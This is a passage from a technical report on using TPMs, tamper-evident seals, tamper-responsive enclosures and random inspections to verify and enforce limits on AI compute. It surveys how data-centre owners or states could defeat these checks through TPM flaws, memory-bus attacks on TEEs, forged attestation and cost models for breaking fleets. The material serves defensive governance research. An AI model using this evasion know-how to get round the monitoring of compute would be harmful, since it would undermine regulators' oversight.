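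If a flaw affects a whole model of TPM, the regulator has to decide whether to revoke thousands of keys that may never have been stolen. Estonia faced this choice in 2017, when the ROCA flaw affected its national identity cards. It suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards until their holders updated them. In AI governance, the equivalent might be to stop accepting reports from any server in a data centre. If the accelerators could run only when those reports were accepted, honest companies would lose their computing power along with any cheats.

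The response to the August 2026 flaws shows how a certificate authority can sometimes avoid this. The Trusted Computing Group offers two ways to deal with the first flaw:

- The authority can have the TPM certify the new key in a different way, and check two names in its response. The names match only if the key came from outside, so the authority can reject false keys even from a TPM that still has the flaw.
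- The authority can keep using credential activation but mark the encrypted message with a new label. Only corrected firmware understands the label, so a machine that returns the right secret must have installed the update.

The first method can also help an authority decide which existing certificates to revoke. Installing the update does not cancel a certificate that an owner had already obtained for a false key, so a regulator should recheck the attestation keys it has certified.

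None of this would protect the processors that *faulTPM* attacked. Their owners can read and change the TPM's records no matter which keys it generates, so the only complete remedy is to replace the processors.

### What the security certificates promise

Manufacturers often advertise a TPM's certificate under the Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating security products. A typical rating is EAL (Evaluation Assurance Level) 4+. The number, from 1 to 7, shows how thoroughly a laboratory examined the product and its design. It does not directly measure how hard the product is to break. The plus sign means that the evaluation included some requirements stricter than those of level 4.

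The more useful rating for AI governance is the attack potential that the chip withstood. European laboratories that test smart cards and similar chips score each successful attack, giving more points if it needs more time, greater expertise, secret knowledge of the design, more sample chips or more specialised equipment. They score developing the attack and repeating it separately, then add the two scores. The successful attack with the lowest total determines the chip's rating.

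| Points for the easiest successful attack | The chip resists attackers of |
|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | No rated potential |
| 16–20 | Basic potential |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic potential |
| 25–30 | Moderate potential |
| 31 or more | High potential |

The Trusted Computing Group's protection profile requires a TPM to resist only attackers with moderate attack potential. A TPM could therefore be certified even if the testing laboratory knew how to break it, as long as the attack required potential beyond that level.

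The points also overstate how hard some attacks are for a data-centre owner. An attack that destroys 100 sample chips scores as harder than one that needs only a few, but an owner with 10,000 servers already has the samples. An attack that takes months to develop also scores highly, but the owner can develop it once and use it on every server. A regulator should give more weight to the cost of repeating an attack than to the total score.

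FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic products, takes a different approach and sets four levels of physical protection:

| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | An opaque covering that shows signs of tampering |
| 3 | A stronger covering, erasure of keys if someone opens a removable cover, and protection or testing against abnormal voltage and temperature |
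| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

A product's physical security level can differ from the overall level on its certificate, so a buyer has to check both. Tamper evidence at level 2 is of little use to a regulator unless somebody inspects the chip.

Evaluators have certified products with serious flaws. Moghimi and colleagues used a timing attack to recover a key from an STMicroelectronics TPM with an EAL 4+ certificate, although the Trusted Computing Group's profile requires protection against such attacks. Products with the ROCA flaw had certificates up to EAL 5+. According to Roche, the flaw behind EUCLEAK went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. A certificate shows that a competent laboratory tried certain methods on a particular version of a product and found no attack easy enough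 to fail it. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out a flaw that a company could exploit on thousands of servers.

Requirements provide even less assurance when nobody tests whether products meet them. Werling and colleagues point out that Winbond's datasheet repeats the industry standard's requirement that the counter be "power glitch aware", yet a simple glitch exposed the counter's key. Microsoft's hardware rules require rollback protection in firmware TPMs, but the two AMD desktops without an RPMC appeared to have none.

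### Certified chips and installed chips

A certificate applies to one combination of hardware and firmware, so a version that fixes a flaw may need a new evaluation. Infineon's corrected library had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation when Roche published EUCLEAK, as far as Roche knew. Until the evaluation finished, a regulator who insisted on certified firmware could end up requiring a version with a known flaw.

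TPMs also vary more than their common standard suggests. *TPMScan* (Švenda et al., 2024) examined keys, technical details and timings from 78 TPM versions by six manufacturers, and found that manufacturers often changed their products in ways that detectably affected the secrets the TPMs generated. A test of one version may therefore provide little evidence about the next, even if both come from the same manufacturer and accept the same commands.

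A regulator would have to approve specific TPM models and firmware versions, and keep testing samples taken from the data centres. Each quote includes the firmware version, which makes routine checks easy. But an owner with a stolen endorsement key can put any version number in a forged quote, so inspectors would also need to examine some chips in person.

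## What would have to be added, and would another chip be a better start?

A standard TPM can't detect that somebody has opened the server around it. Some TPMs react to attacks on the chip itself, but an owner can take off the server's cover, connect equipment to the board and swap the accelerators while the TPM keeps signing quotes. A governance guarantee that has to withstand such an owner needs both a secure enclosure and a processor that can examine the accelerator's work. Several other security chips come closer than a TPM to meeting one of these needs, but none meets both.

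### Seals that show tampering

A tamper-evident seal is a tag, label or wire loop designed to show a mark if anyone removes and replaces it. An inspector fits it across a joint in the server's case, photographs its unique pattern, and compares the seal with the photograph on the next visit. Petrie and Aarne propose using the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear materials. They estimate that adapting existing methods to AI accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years and could produce usable results within one to three years.

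A seal can deter an owner from opening the case but can't prevent it, and it deters only if the owner wants to avoid getting caught and somebody inspects the seal. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, although Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

Seal quality matters a great deal when inspectors check only a sample. Suppose an owner opens 100 of 10,000 sealed servers and an inspector examines 300 at random. If the inspector can recognize every broken seal, the chance of finding at least one is 95%. If the owner can restore nine out of ten seals perfectly, the chance falls to about 26%. Cameras help because they may record someone opening a server even if the seal later looks intact, but the regulator has to control the recordings.

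Seals don't interfere with cooling, since air or liquid can still flow through the case. Repairs are a bigger problem because every repair breaks a seal. Unless somebody independent watches the work, the owner can disguise tampering as maintenance.

### Enclosures that react

A tamper-responsive enclosure typically has a fine conductive track running back and forth through its walls. A circuit inside constantly measures the track's resistance or capacitance. If somebody drills through the wall, the measurement changes, and the circuit erases the keys within milliseconds. A battery keeps the circuit running when the server has no power, since an attacker could otherwise unplug the server before drilling. Designers can add sensors for radiation, laser light, abnormal voltage and sudden temperature changes. The design is safer if each sensor can trigger the erasure independently, because an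 attacker then can't disable them all at a single point.

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a prototype that uses radio waves to monitor the space inside a case. A transmitter and receiver record how the waves travel around the case's contents, and a large enough change in this pattern raises an alarm. According to Petrie and Aarne, the tests used only metal probes. A follow-up, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), points out that the original design assumed attackers could not predict how their tampering would affect the signal. A determined attacker might copy the environment inside the case and practise on the copy. A data centre owner would not need to build a copy, because it already has thousands of identical servers.

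Erasing the keys prevents the chip from signing any more reports, but the accelerator still works. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that somebody can investigate when the signals stop. To enforce a limit on future use, the response to a break-in must also disable the accelerator. One option is to damage it with a surge of voltage from capacitors, which manufacturers could add to existing designs. Another is to spread antifuses (one-time electrical switches) through the accelerator and trigger them when somebody breaks in. This would be more thorough, but the accelerator's designer would have to include them from the start.

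A more drastic approach is to destroy the chip physically. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025), the abstract of a conference talk, reports eight tests of small explosive charges on the P100, an old NVIDIA GPU. Four tests destroyed the chip, one knocked it off its board, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The project still has to connect the charge to tamper sensors and build a container that makes the charge safe to transport and install.

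False alarms are expensive when the response is permanent. If 10,000 accelerators each had their own enclosure with a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm per year, the owner would lose about ten working accelerators annually. A false alarm would do less harm if the enclosure only erased keys, because an inspector could examine the accelerator and arrange a new key.

### Walls that contain the key

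A physically unclonable function (PUF) produces a key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. In an enclosure, these could be differences in the electrical properties of a mesh in the walls. Each time the device starts, it measures the mesh and calculates the key from the result. If somebody has made a hole in the wall, the device calculates the wrong key, so it can't sign valid reports or decrypt its data. A PUF needs no battery and leaves no stored key for an attacker to find when the power is off.

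Petrie and Aarne warn that measuring the mesh may take seconds, too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine, so the enclosure may need active sensors as well. They also warn that while the device is using the key, an attacker's probe might read it from the ordinary wires and registers it passes through.

The third weakness is that losing the key stops an accelerator only if it needs something encrypted with that key, such as its firmware. A single employee of the manufacturer could leak an unencrypted copy of the firmware, and an owner who obtained it could restart every accelerator whose enclosure had been opened. A PUF is therefore more useful for protecting signed reports than for switching off chips.

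### Getting 1,200 watts through a sealed wall

Security enclosures have protected small cryptographic devices for decades, but AI chips produce far more heat. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that nobody has extensively tested existing anti-tamper methods on such chips.

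Petrie and Aarne suggest several places for the wall:

| What the enclosure contains | How the heat gets out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The chip, but not its cooling plate | Through the wall itself | The wall must be very thin and conduct heat very well |
| The chip and an air-cooled heatsink | Air flows through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path inside | The foam must let air in and keep probes out |
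| The chip and a liquid-cooled plate | Pipes pass through the wall | Each pipe opening needs its own protection |
| The chip and a closed loop of liquid | A heat exchanger in the wall passes heat to a second liquid outside | Nobody can repair a leak without opening the enclosure |

Water that warms by 10°C has to flow at about 1.7 litres a minute to remove 1,200 watts. NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs, would need about 124 litres a minute if each GPU produced that much heat, so a rack-sized enclosure would need large pipes through its walls.

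Heat can also distort the sensors' readings. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree, so a copper mesh that warms by 40°C when a training run begins has about 16% more resistance. The monitoring circuit has to allow for this change and still detect a small hole in the mesh.

Petrie and colleagues would allow one guarantee processor to manage several AI chips in a shared enclosure. A large enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around one model of accelerator. But an attacker who opens it can reach all the chips inside, and the owner will need to open it more often for repairs.

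Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones, or at most about 360. At that rate, an enclosure with one accelerator would have a hardware fault about every six and a half years, while one with 72 would have about 11 a year. Not every fault requires a repair inside the enclosure, but a data centre could not destroy 72 GPUs each time one needed replacing. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so the system can keep running after a few failures. This would be easier in an NVL72, where the GPUs communicate through central switches, than in the grids that connect Google's own AI chips.

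### The strongest enclosures on sale

Petrie and Aarne count four devices certified at level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140, all made by IBM or Private Machines. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) covers the IBM 4770, a plug-in card that does cryptographic work inside a tamper-responsive boundary. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) covers Private Machines' ENFORCER R1, whose enclosure immediately erases the device's secrets when someone tampers with it.

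Private Machines also puts general-purpose servers inside such enclosures. *Private Machines*, a product page from its business partner HashiCorp, describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first level 4 server suitable for cloud computing and says it can run HashiCorp's software inside the enclosure. Such a server is closer to what AI governance needs than a cryptographic card is, although an accelerator would be much harder to cool.

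NIST issued both certificates under an older standard, FIPS 140-2, and the IBM 4770's had a sunset date of 21 September 2026. Gervis (2025), in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*, explained that all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates would become "historical" on that day, and that vendors could no longer use them to support new sales to US federal agencies. The devices are no weaker, but a regulator who wants a current certificate has to look for one under FIPS 140-3. Private Machines' next model, the ENFORCER R2, was awaiting review under the newer standard in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. Utimaco (2026) announced in May that a general-purpose security module had been certified under FIPS 140-3 at level 3, one level lower.

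Nobody has publicly broken any of the four devices. Researchers did extract keys from an older related device, the IBM 4758, which was the first to pass the original FIPS 140-1 standard at level 4. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* explains that they exploited IBM's software for cash machines to make the device export its keys, without having to open it. They needed about 20 minutes with the device, one employee's permission to combine parts of keys, and a $995 circuit board.

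*Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* describes a version of the attack that collected the necessary data in one 10-minute session. Arnold (2002), replying for IBM on a mailing list, said that the company had fixed the flaw and knew of no reported attacks that used it. The attack extracted the keys through the software, without breaching the enclosure. A guarantee processor would face the same danger, especially if many parties could update the rules it ran.

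Petrie and Aarne conclude from public research that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that states can probably defeat them. They find it hard to estimate how much each additional device would cost a state to attack, partly because manufacturers keep the details of their enclosures secret to protect them. This secrecy may slow an attacker, but it also prevents a treaty partner from judging whether the enclosure is good enough.

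### Other security chips

An enclosure could protect a chip more capable than a TPM. The obvious candidates differ mainly in who can program them and how close they are to the accelerator.

Microsoft's Pluton avoids the exposed bus of a discrete TPM, but Microsoft controls its firmware, and manufacturers do not put it in AI accelerators. Apple does not sell its Secure Enclave to other companies. *Cryptographic Testing*, a list of products tested by the laboratory atsec, includes Apple key-storage modules at FIPS level 2 overall, some with level 3 physical protection, and the cryptographic engine of a Nuvoton TPM at level 1.

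Google and the non-profit company lowRISC started OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip. Others can inspect and change the design, write firmware for it and include it in a larger chip. Petrie and Aarne name it as a possible foundation for a guarantee processor and estimate that designing a suitable circuit block would take 10 to 40 person-years.

Caliptra is another open-source design, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, for use inside data-centre chips. It measures the firmware of the chip that contains it and signs the results. All four companies design AI accelerators, so Caliptra has an unusually direct route into them. But like a TPM, it attests to firmware and does not check what the accelerator computes.

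TROPIC01, from the Czech company Tropic Square, is a separate chip that stores keys and signs data, and outsiders can audit its design. It would be a more transparent replacement for a TPM but would do much the same job.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a larger device that banks and certificate authorities use to protect important keys. sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* describes one, a programmable card that plugs into a server's PCIe slot. A device in such a slot could potentially read an accelerator's memory, but Petrie and Aarne warn that NVIDIA's confidential computing currently blocks this access and that a sophisticated attacker might falsify the readings on their way to the device.

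| Starting point | Can it run a regulator's program? | Open design? | Physical resistance | What it can observe | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete TPM | No | Public standard, secret chip design | Tested chip, exposed wires | Only what software sends | On sale for about $1 |
| Microsoft Pluton | Only with Microsoft's help | No | No exposed TPM bus, but it keeps records on an outside flash chip | Only what software sends | In some PC processors |
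| Apple's Secure Enclave | Only with Apple's help | No | Level 3 for some key-storage modules | Nothing in an AI server | Only in Apple's products |
| OpenTitan | Yes | Yes | Depends on the finished chip | Whatever the chip's designer connects | Needs adapting |
| Caliptra | With the accelerator maker's help | Yes | Depends on the chip that contains it | The accelerator's firmware | Needs new accelerators |
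| TROPIC01 | No | Largely | Protected chip, exposed wires | Only what software sends | On sale |
| HSM | Yes, on programmable models | Usually not | Up to level 4 | Possibly the accelerator's memory | On sale |
| Server processor's trusted execution environment | Yes | Mostly not | Weak against attacks on memory wires | Work the server sends to the accelerator | Widely available |

OpenTitan is a better start than a TPM for a new guarantee processor because it can run the necessary checks and outsiders can examine it. A project that has to use finished parts would get more computing ability and physical protection from an HSM than from a TPM. However, an HSM protects only itself, so the owner could still tamper with the accelerator outside it.

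*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out protections against the most capable attackers, calls for accelerators with their own hardware identity, secure key storage and tamper protection. It warns that these features take years to develop, and that customers have to approach manufacturers while they are still planning a chip's architecture.

### Cheap attacks on trusted execution environments

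The trusted execution environment (TEE) of a server processor looks like the easiest alternative, because it can run any program and data centres already have it. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory so that the server's other software can't read it. In late 2025, three research projects showed that someone with access to the memory wires could defeat this protection cheaply.

| Attack | Type of memory | Approximate equipment cost | Outcome |
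|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | $50 | Gave access to data that Intel's SGX protected, and defeated attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys and also undermined AMD's and NVIDIA's protections |

All three attacks exploit the fact that the processors' memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted block. An attacker can therefore learn about the data from repeated blocks, or put an old block back, without knowing the encryption key.

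The stolen attestation keys matter most for governance. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that an attacker with such a key can change a program inside the TEE and still send a valid assurance that it is secure. The key also lets another manufacturer's processor pass as a protected Intel one. NVIDIA's GPU reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine, the software-based computer that a cloud customer rents, and TEE.fail exploited this too. An attacker can borrow a genuine report from a different GPU, much as the cuckoo attack borrows another server's TPM.

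Intel and AMD responded that these products were not designed to prevent physical attacks on memory. NVIDIA said that physical controls could reduce the risk. Neither answer helps a regulator when the data centre's guards work for the owner. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* confirms that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, and adds that memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the server processor's TEE. A weakness in the server processor can therefore affect the accelerator too.

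TEE.fail suggests adding a changing 64-bit counter to each 64-bit piece of data before encryption, so that encrypted blocks would no longer repeat. This would roughly double the memory the protected data needs. Rob Stubbs, in a comment under Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that protecting a whole system against physical attack would require the anti-tamper mechanisms used in HSMs.

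VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. That should make simple eavesdropping much harder. But the 2025 attacks succeeded against memory that was already encrypted, so a regulator would need to know whether the new encryption prevents an attacker from using repeated or old data.

In earlier work, Buhren, Werling and Seifert extracted TEE keys from AMD's first generation of EPYC server processors through firmware flaws (*Insecure Until Proven Updated*, 2019). A key from one processor could help an attacker impersonate or compromise other processors without those flaws. AMD had already corrected the firmware, but the processors still accepted older versions, so no software update could fully solve the problem.

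### What developers have built

Public prototypes cover separate parts of a guarantee system. The power-measuring guarantee processor mentioned earlier can observe an accelerator from outside. A team listed by PL Network, a directory of technology projects, says it has raised philanthropic seed funding and demonstrated prototypes of open, tamper-proof computing hardware that could enforce export controls or safety rules.

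The company TamperSec is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a job advert, jonathan h says the company's product prevents nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, and asks for engineers to design sensor layers and conductive tracks. These are the company's own claims, and there are no published test results to support them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) still lists tamper-proof accelerator enclosures among proposed solutions.

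Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that a complete flexHEG system would cost an outside team $10 million to $100 million to develop. If the system proved easy to integrate with existing hardware, deployment could follow in two to four years. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for accelerator designers to include the system in new products.

Some researchers would avoid much of this work by securing the building. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes combining cheap enclosures, sensors, signal jamming and surprise inspections in a guarded facility. The paper estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the computing cluster, but this estimate comes from only three weeks of research.

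The design is meant to limit secret communication out of the cluster to a few kilobits a second. At five kilobits a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 50 years, but a short message could still get out. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also proposes using existing parts, and its system likewise depends on access controls, guards and inspections.

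RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies can already use proven technology to build facilities that protect AI models from advanced state attackers. In RAND's design, however, the owner wants the protection to work. A regulator could use similar facilities only if the guards and inspectors did not answer solely to the owner.

### A TPM inside an enclosure

A TPM could still be useful as one component of a stronger system that puts the AI accelerator, a checking processor, the TPM and a tamper controller in one enclosure. Geerling's *Secure Computing with Zymbit's D35* shows a small commercial computer with a similar arrangement. It has a Raspberry Pi as its main processor, a separate security board, four tamper switches and a battery.

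The checking processor could be a modified version of a part that AI servers already contain. The network interface controller, which Petrie and Aarne prefer for an interlock, is on the main data path and can read the accelerators' memory. Amazon already installs its own network controllers in NVL72 systems, which suggests that outside designs are practical. A server's plug-in management module would be easier to replace, but it is not on the main data path, so an attacker might be able to give it false readings more easily. NVIDIA's GPUs also contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, at least one of which can reach everything on the chip, but only NVIDIA could reprogram them.

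A standard TPM has no connection to the enclosure's sensors, but its policies offer a way to link them. The system could work like this:

1. Before anyone closes the enclosure, an inspector records the public keys of the TPM, the tamper controller and the accelerator in one certificate.
2. The TPM connects to the checking processor instead of the server's main processor. Its PCRs therefore record which checking program has started.
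3. The TPM's signing key has a policy that requires the approved PCR values and a fresh signature from the tamper controller.
4. The checking processor measures the accelerator's work and prepares a report.
5. The TPM generates a random number. If the sensors show no tampering, the controller signs that number, and the TPM then signs the report.
6. If somebody opens the enclosure, the controller erases its own key from battery-powered memory. The TPM can no longer receive the approval it needs, so it refuses to sign.

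This arrangement also addresses two earlier problems. The enclosure covers the wires that allow bus attacks, and the inspector's certificate links the TPM to a particular accelerator. The accelerator should still demand a signed answer before each period of work. Otherwise, an owner could break the enclosure, lose the signing key, and keep computing without reporting.

| Part | What it contributes | What an attacker gains by defeating it |
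|---|---|---|
| Enclosure and tamper controller | Keep tools away from the other parts and withdraw approval after a break-in | Access to the wires, and so a chance to send the TPM false measurements |
| Checking processor | Measures the work and applies the rules | False reports with genuine signatures |
| TPM | Protects the signing key and stores the licence counter | Forged reports, or a counter that returns to an earlier value |
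| Accelerator's firmware | Stops work when no valid answer arrives | Computing without a licence |

The TPM provides a second barrier if the enclosure fails. If an attacker sets off the sensors, the TPM will not sign, so the attacker has to extract the key from inside the chip. Without a separate key-storage chip, the key might be in a network controller not designed to resist such an attack.

A purpose-built guarantee processor could have its own protected keys and counters, which would make the TPM largely unnecessary. Designers might still keep a TPM from a different manufacturer and require both chips to sign each report, so that a single stolen key would not be enough to forge one.

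## Against which adversaries would a TPM-based guarantee be secure enough?

Sealed servers with TPMs, checked by random inspections, could probably deter a company that fears exposure, but they would not restrain a government that has openly abandoned a treaty. Whether the guarantee is secure enough depends on how many machines the attacker has to compromise and whether it minds getting caught.

Petrie and Aarne consider four uses of hardware guarantees: domestic oversight of AI companies, verification of a treaty, enforcement of a treaty, and protection of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. For each use, they want enough security to make circumvention not worthwhile for "most actors in most circumstances", rather than perfect security. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape detection, whereas an overt one breaks the rules openly.

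### The cost of breaking many machines

A simple model gives the cost of an attack on n machines as

F + n·c

F is the one-time cost of developing the attack, and c is the cost of repeating it on each machine. Both include labour. The figures below are invented, but their relative sizes roughly follow the attacks described in earlier sections.

| | Restarting the TPM through its wires | Extracting a firmware TPM's secrets | Opening a discrete TPM |
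|---|---|---|---|
| Development, F | $50,000 | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Each machine, c | $50 | $500 | $50,000 |
| Total for one machine | $50,050 | $200,500 | $1.05 million |
| Total for 10,000 machines | $550,000 | $5.2 million | $501 million |

If escaping a licence is worth $20,000 per server, a company with 10,000 servers would gain $200 million by doing so. Either of the cheaper attacks would pay for itself many times over, but opening every chip would cost more than it gained. An attack pays if the gain per machine exceeds c + F/n, where c is the cost of attacking each machine and F/n is its share of the research cost. Across 10,000 servers, $1 million of research adds only $100 per server, so the security of a fleet-wide licence depends almost entirely on a high c.

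A thief who wants a model's weights may need to break only one machine. If the weights are worth $100 million to a rival, all three attacks cost far less than that, and raising c from $50 to $50,000 makes almost no difference. A licence has the same problem if one stolen secret unlocks every server, because c then falls to zero after the first server.

Petrie and Aarne point out that the attacker's success rate also matters. If a failed attempt destroys a server worth $240,000, an attacker who succeeds nine times in ten loses about $27,000 of hardware for each success, while one who succeeds half the time loses $240,000. A tamper-responsive enclosure that disables the accelerators can therefore protect a fleet even if a skilled attacker sometimes gets through it.

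### What random inspections find

The formula for spot-checking an accelerator's work also applies to servers. If an owner has altered a fraction f of them and inspectors check k at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of servers altered | 30 inspected | 300 inspected | 3,000 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

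The size of the fleet hardly affects how well checking a sample of servers works, provided that the same share has been altered. Checking 300 servers is about as effective in a data centre with 100,000 as in one with 10,000.

Even a small share of a fleet could be useful to a cheat. Petrie and Aarne note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 GPUs in 56 days. At eight GPUs per server, that is 256 servers, or 2.6% of a fleet of 10,000, and 300 inspections would have a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one of them. If newer chips cut the number to 85 servers, the chance would still be about 92%.

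These results depend on two assumptions. First, inspectors must choose machines at random, without the owner steering them away from particular ones. Petrie and Aarne expect a cheat to report a few altered devices as "lost", so inspectors should draw their sample from a register and count a missing server as a failed check. Second, tampering must leave traces that inspectors can recognise, because otherwise 3,000 inspections are no better than 30. A software attack leaves no mark on the case, and an owner can clip a device onto an unsealed circuit board and remove it before the visit.

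Detection deters a covert adversary because it brings a penalty. If P is the chance of detection and L is the loss from getting caught, the owner has to weigh its gain against

F + n·c + P·L

If the company gains $20,000 per altered server, altering ten of 10,000 servers gains it $200,000. With 300 inspections, it runs a 26% risk of a fine. If the fine is $100 million, the expected loss is $26 million, or 130 times the gain. An overt adversary has already accepted the consequences, so the expected loss from the fine drops out of its calculation.

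### Four kinds of attacker

Petrie and Aarne describe the attackers but do not rate TPMs against them, so the ratings below are judgements based on the attacks and defences in earlier sections. A "bare" TPM is in an ordinary server. An "inspected" TPM is in a sealed server that inspectors visit at random. An "enclosed" TPM shares a tamper-responsive enclosure with the accelerator and a processor that checks its work.

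| Use | Attacker | Machines to break | Bare TPM | Inspected TPM | Enclosed TPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | AI company, covert | Perhaps hundreds | Weak if the company owns the servers | Probably enough | Probably more than necessary |
| Treaty verification | State, covert | Hundreds or more | No | Only with other evidence | Plausible, if every party trusts the parts |
| Treaty enforcement | State, covert or overt | Thousands to millions | No | No | Might delay a breakout |
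| Protection of weights | Spy or rogue employee, usually covert | One | Helps against some thefts | Slightly better | Better, but doubtful against a state |

### Domestic oversight

Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheats its own government to involve only a few trusted employees, because it has to keep the secret. This would limit how many servers it could alter by hand. But their example of corporate cheating, the Volkswagen emissions scandal, suggests that a larger group can also keep a secret. Dozens of employees took part in changes that let cars falsely pass emissions tests, and the deception still lasted for years.

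The company might prefer a firmware flaw to physical tampering, because it could later claim it had just been slow to install an update. A regulator can remove this excuse by rejecting quotes from outdated firmware. The company could also cheat without attacking the TPM, by secretly connecting two clusters it had declared as separate or by exploiting a loophole in the definition of a training run. The TPM would then sign accurate measurements that missed the violation, so inspectors would also have to examine the network cables and the rules.

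Many developers rent their computers from cloud companies. A developer that can reach a server only over the internet cannot touch the TPM's wires, so even a bare TPM could give useful evidence if the cloud company is honest. That condition is harder to meet when the cloud company trains its own models, as Google does, or has invested in the developer.

### Treaty verification

A state has more people and better tools, and it routinely keeps secrets as part of its security work. Petrie and Aarne suggest that hundreds of specialists might take part in a covert operation. But the state wants to appear compliant, so seals, random inspections and foreign intelligence agencies still deter it.

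The guarantee is harder to secure if the states under inspection help design or manufacture the hardware. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an enclosure deliberately made weak to one type of laser attack. With TPMs, a government could press a manufacturer on its territory to certify endorsement keys and hand over copies. Software on any machine could then produce valid quotes, and inspectors would find no broken seal because nobody had needed to open a chip.

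Requiring signatures from several manufacturers' TPMs would guard against one corrupt manufacturer, but not against false measurements from a compromised processor. The signatures would be more convincing if combined with evidence that the owner could not fake in the same way. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding sensors and having intelligence agencies search for attempts at circumvention.

### Treaty enforcement

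A state that has decided to break a treaty openly no longer needs to avoid breaking seals. It could assign thousands of experts to find a flaw, and a software flaw might unlock the whole fleet at once. Without a software flaw, it would need a physical attack that technicians could repeat reliably.

The guarantee might still delay the state. Suppose it owns 100,000 servers and needs three hours to break each one. A thousand technicians would need 300 hours each, or seven and a half working weeks. Other governments could use those weeks to respond, if they noticed. They should not count on extra time while the state develops the attack, because it could have done that in secret before leaving the treaty.

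Petrie and Aarne consider it an open research problem to build an enclosure that could withstand a state attacking it openly, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better placed to judge whether this is feasible. A TPM adds little against such a state, because its counter can limit a licence only while the accelerator refuses to run without a signed answer, and the state's engineers would be free to attack that check directly.

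### Protection of model weights

An owner who is protecting model weights from thieves can use measures that would fail against a dishonest owner, such as guards who keep attackers away from the servers and a start-up PIN that the thief doesn't know. A TPM can seal a disk's encryption key, and it can attest to a server's software before another machine sends that server the weights.

The model weights have to be readable in the accelerator's memory while the model runs, and the TPM does not protect that memory. A rogue employee with permission to use the server might copy the weights without attacking the TPM. One successful theft is enough, and inspecting 300 machines out of 10,000 gives only a 3% chance of catching an attack on a single machine. Even if an inspection does catch the attack, the weights may already be gone.

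The hardest case combines this problem with a hostile owner. Petrie and colleagues suggest that one state could let another run its model on protected hardware but not copy or modify it. The second state would have unlimited time with the machines, and breaking one would give it the weights permanently, even if the machine's key were later revoked.

### What happened when games began checking TPMs

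Online games are a large real-world test of TPMs against people who own the machines. Cheat programs can show a player where opponents are hiding or aim automatically. The player installs the cheat willingly and helps it evade detection.

*Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined 80 websites that sold cheats, typically for $10 to $240 a month, and tested the defences of 11 shooting games. Cheats were on sale for every game, but prices were higher for games with stronger defences, with a correlation of 0.948. Cheats for Valorant, which had the strongest defence, worked 50% of the time on average, compared with 86% for Counter-Strike 2. The tests covered software defences, not TPMs, and 11 games are too few to establish causation. Still, the results suggest that a defence can make cheating more expensive and less reliable even if it can be beaten.

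Riot Games began requiring TPMs for Valorant on Windows 11 computers in September 2021. Tom's Hardware's *Valorant Enforcing TPM on Windows 11 PCs to Keep Cheaters at Bay* explains that this let Riot ban a computer by its TPM's permanent key, so that a cheater could not return by opening a new account. According to excors (2025), in *Yes for DRM*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, cheaters can evade this by using a separate TPM chip and replacing it after each ban. This works because Riot has to accept TPMs it has never seen before, so it would fail against a regulator with a complete register of endorsement keys.

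Activision tightened its checks in stages. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) described using TPM attestation to show its servers that a player's PC was in a trusted state. In February 2026, Activision announced that Microsoft's cloud service would verify PCs before ranked matches in Call of Duty, to counter attempts to bypass existing protections. By June, according to Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026), players whose PCs failed verification could play only a few modes, separately from other players.

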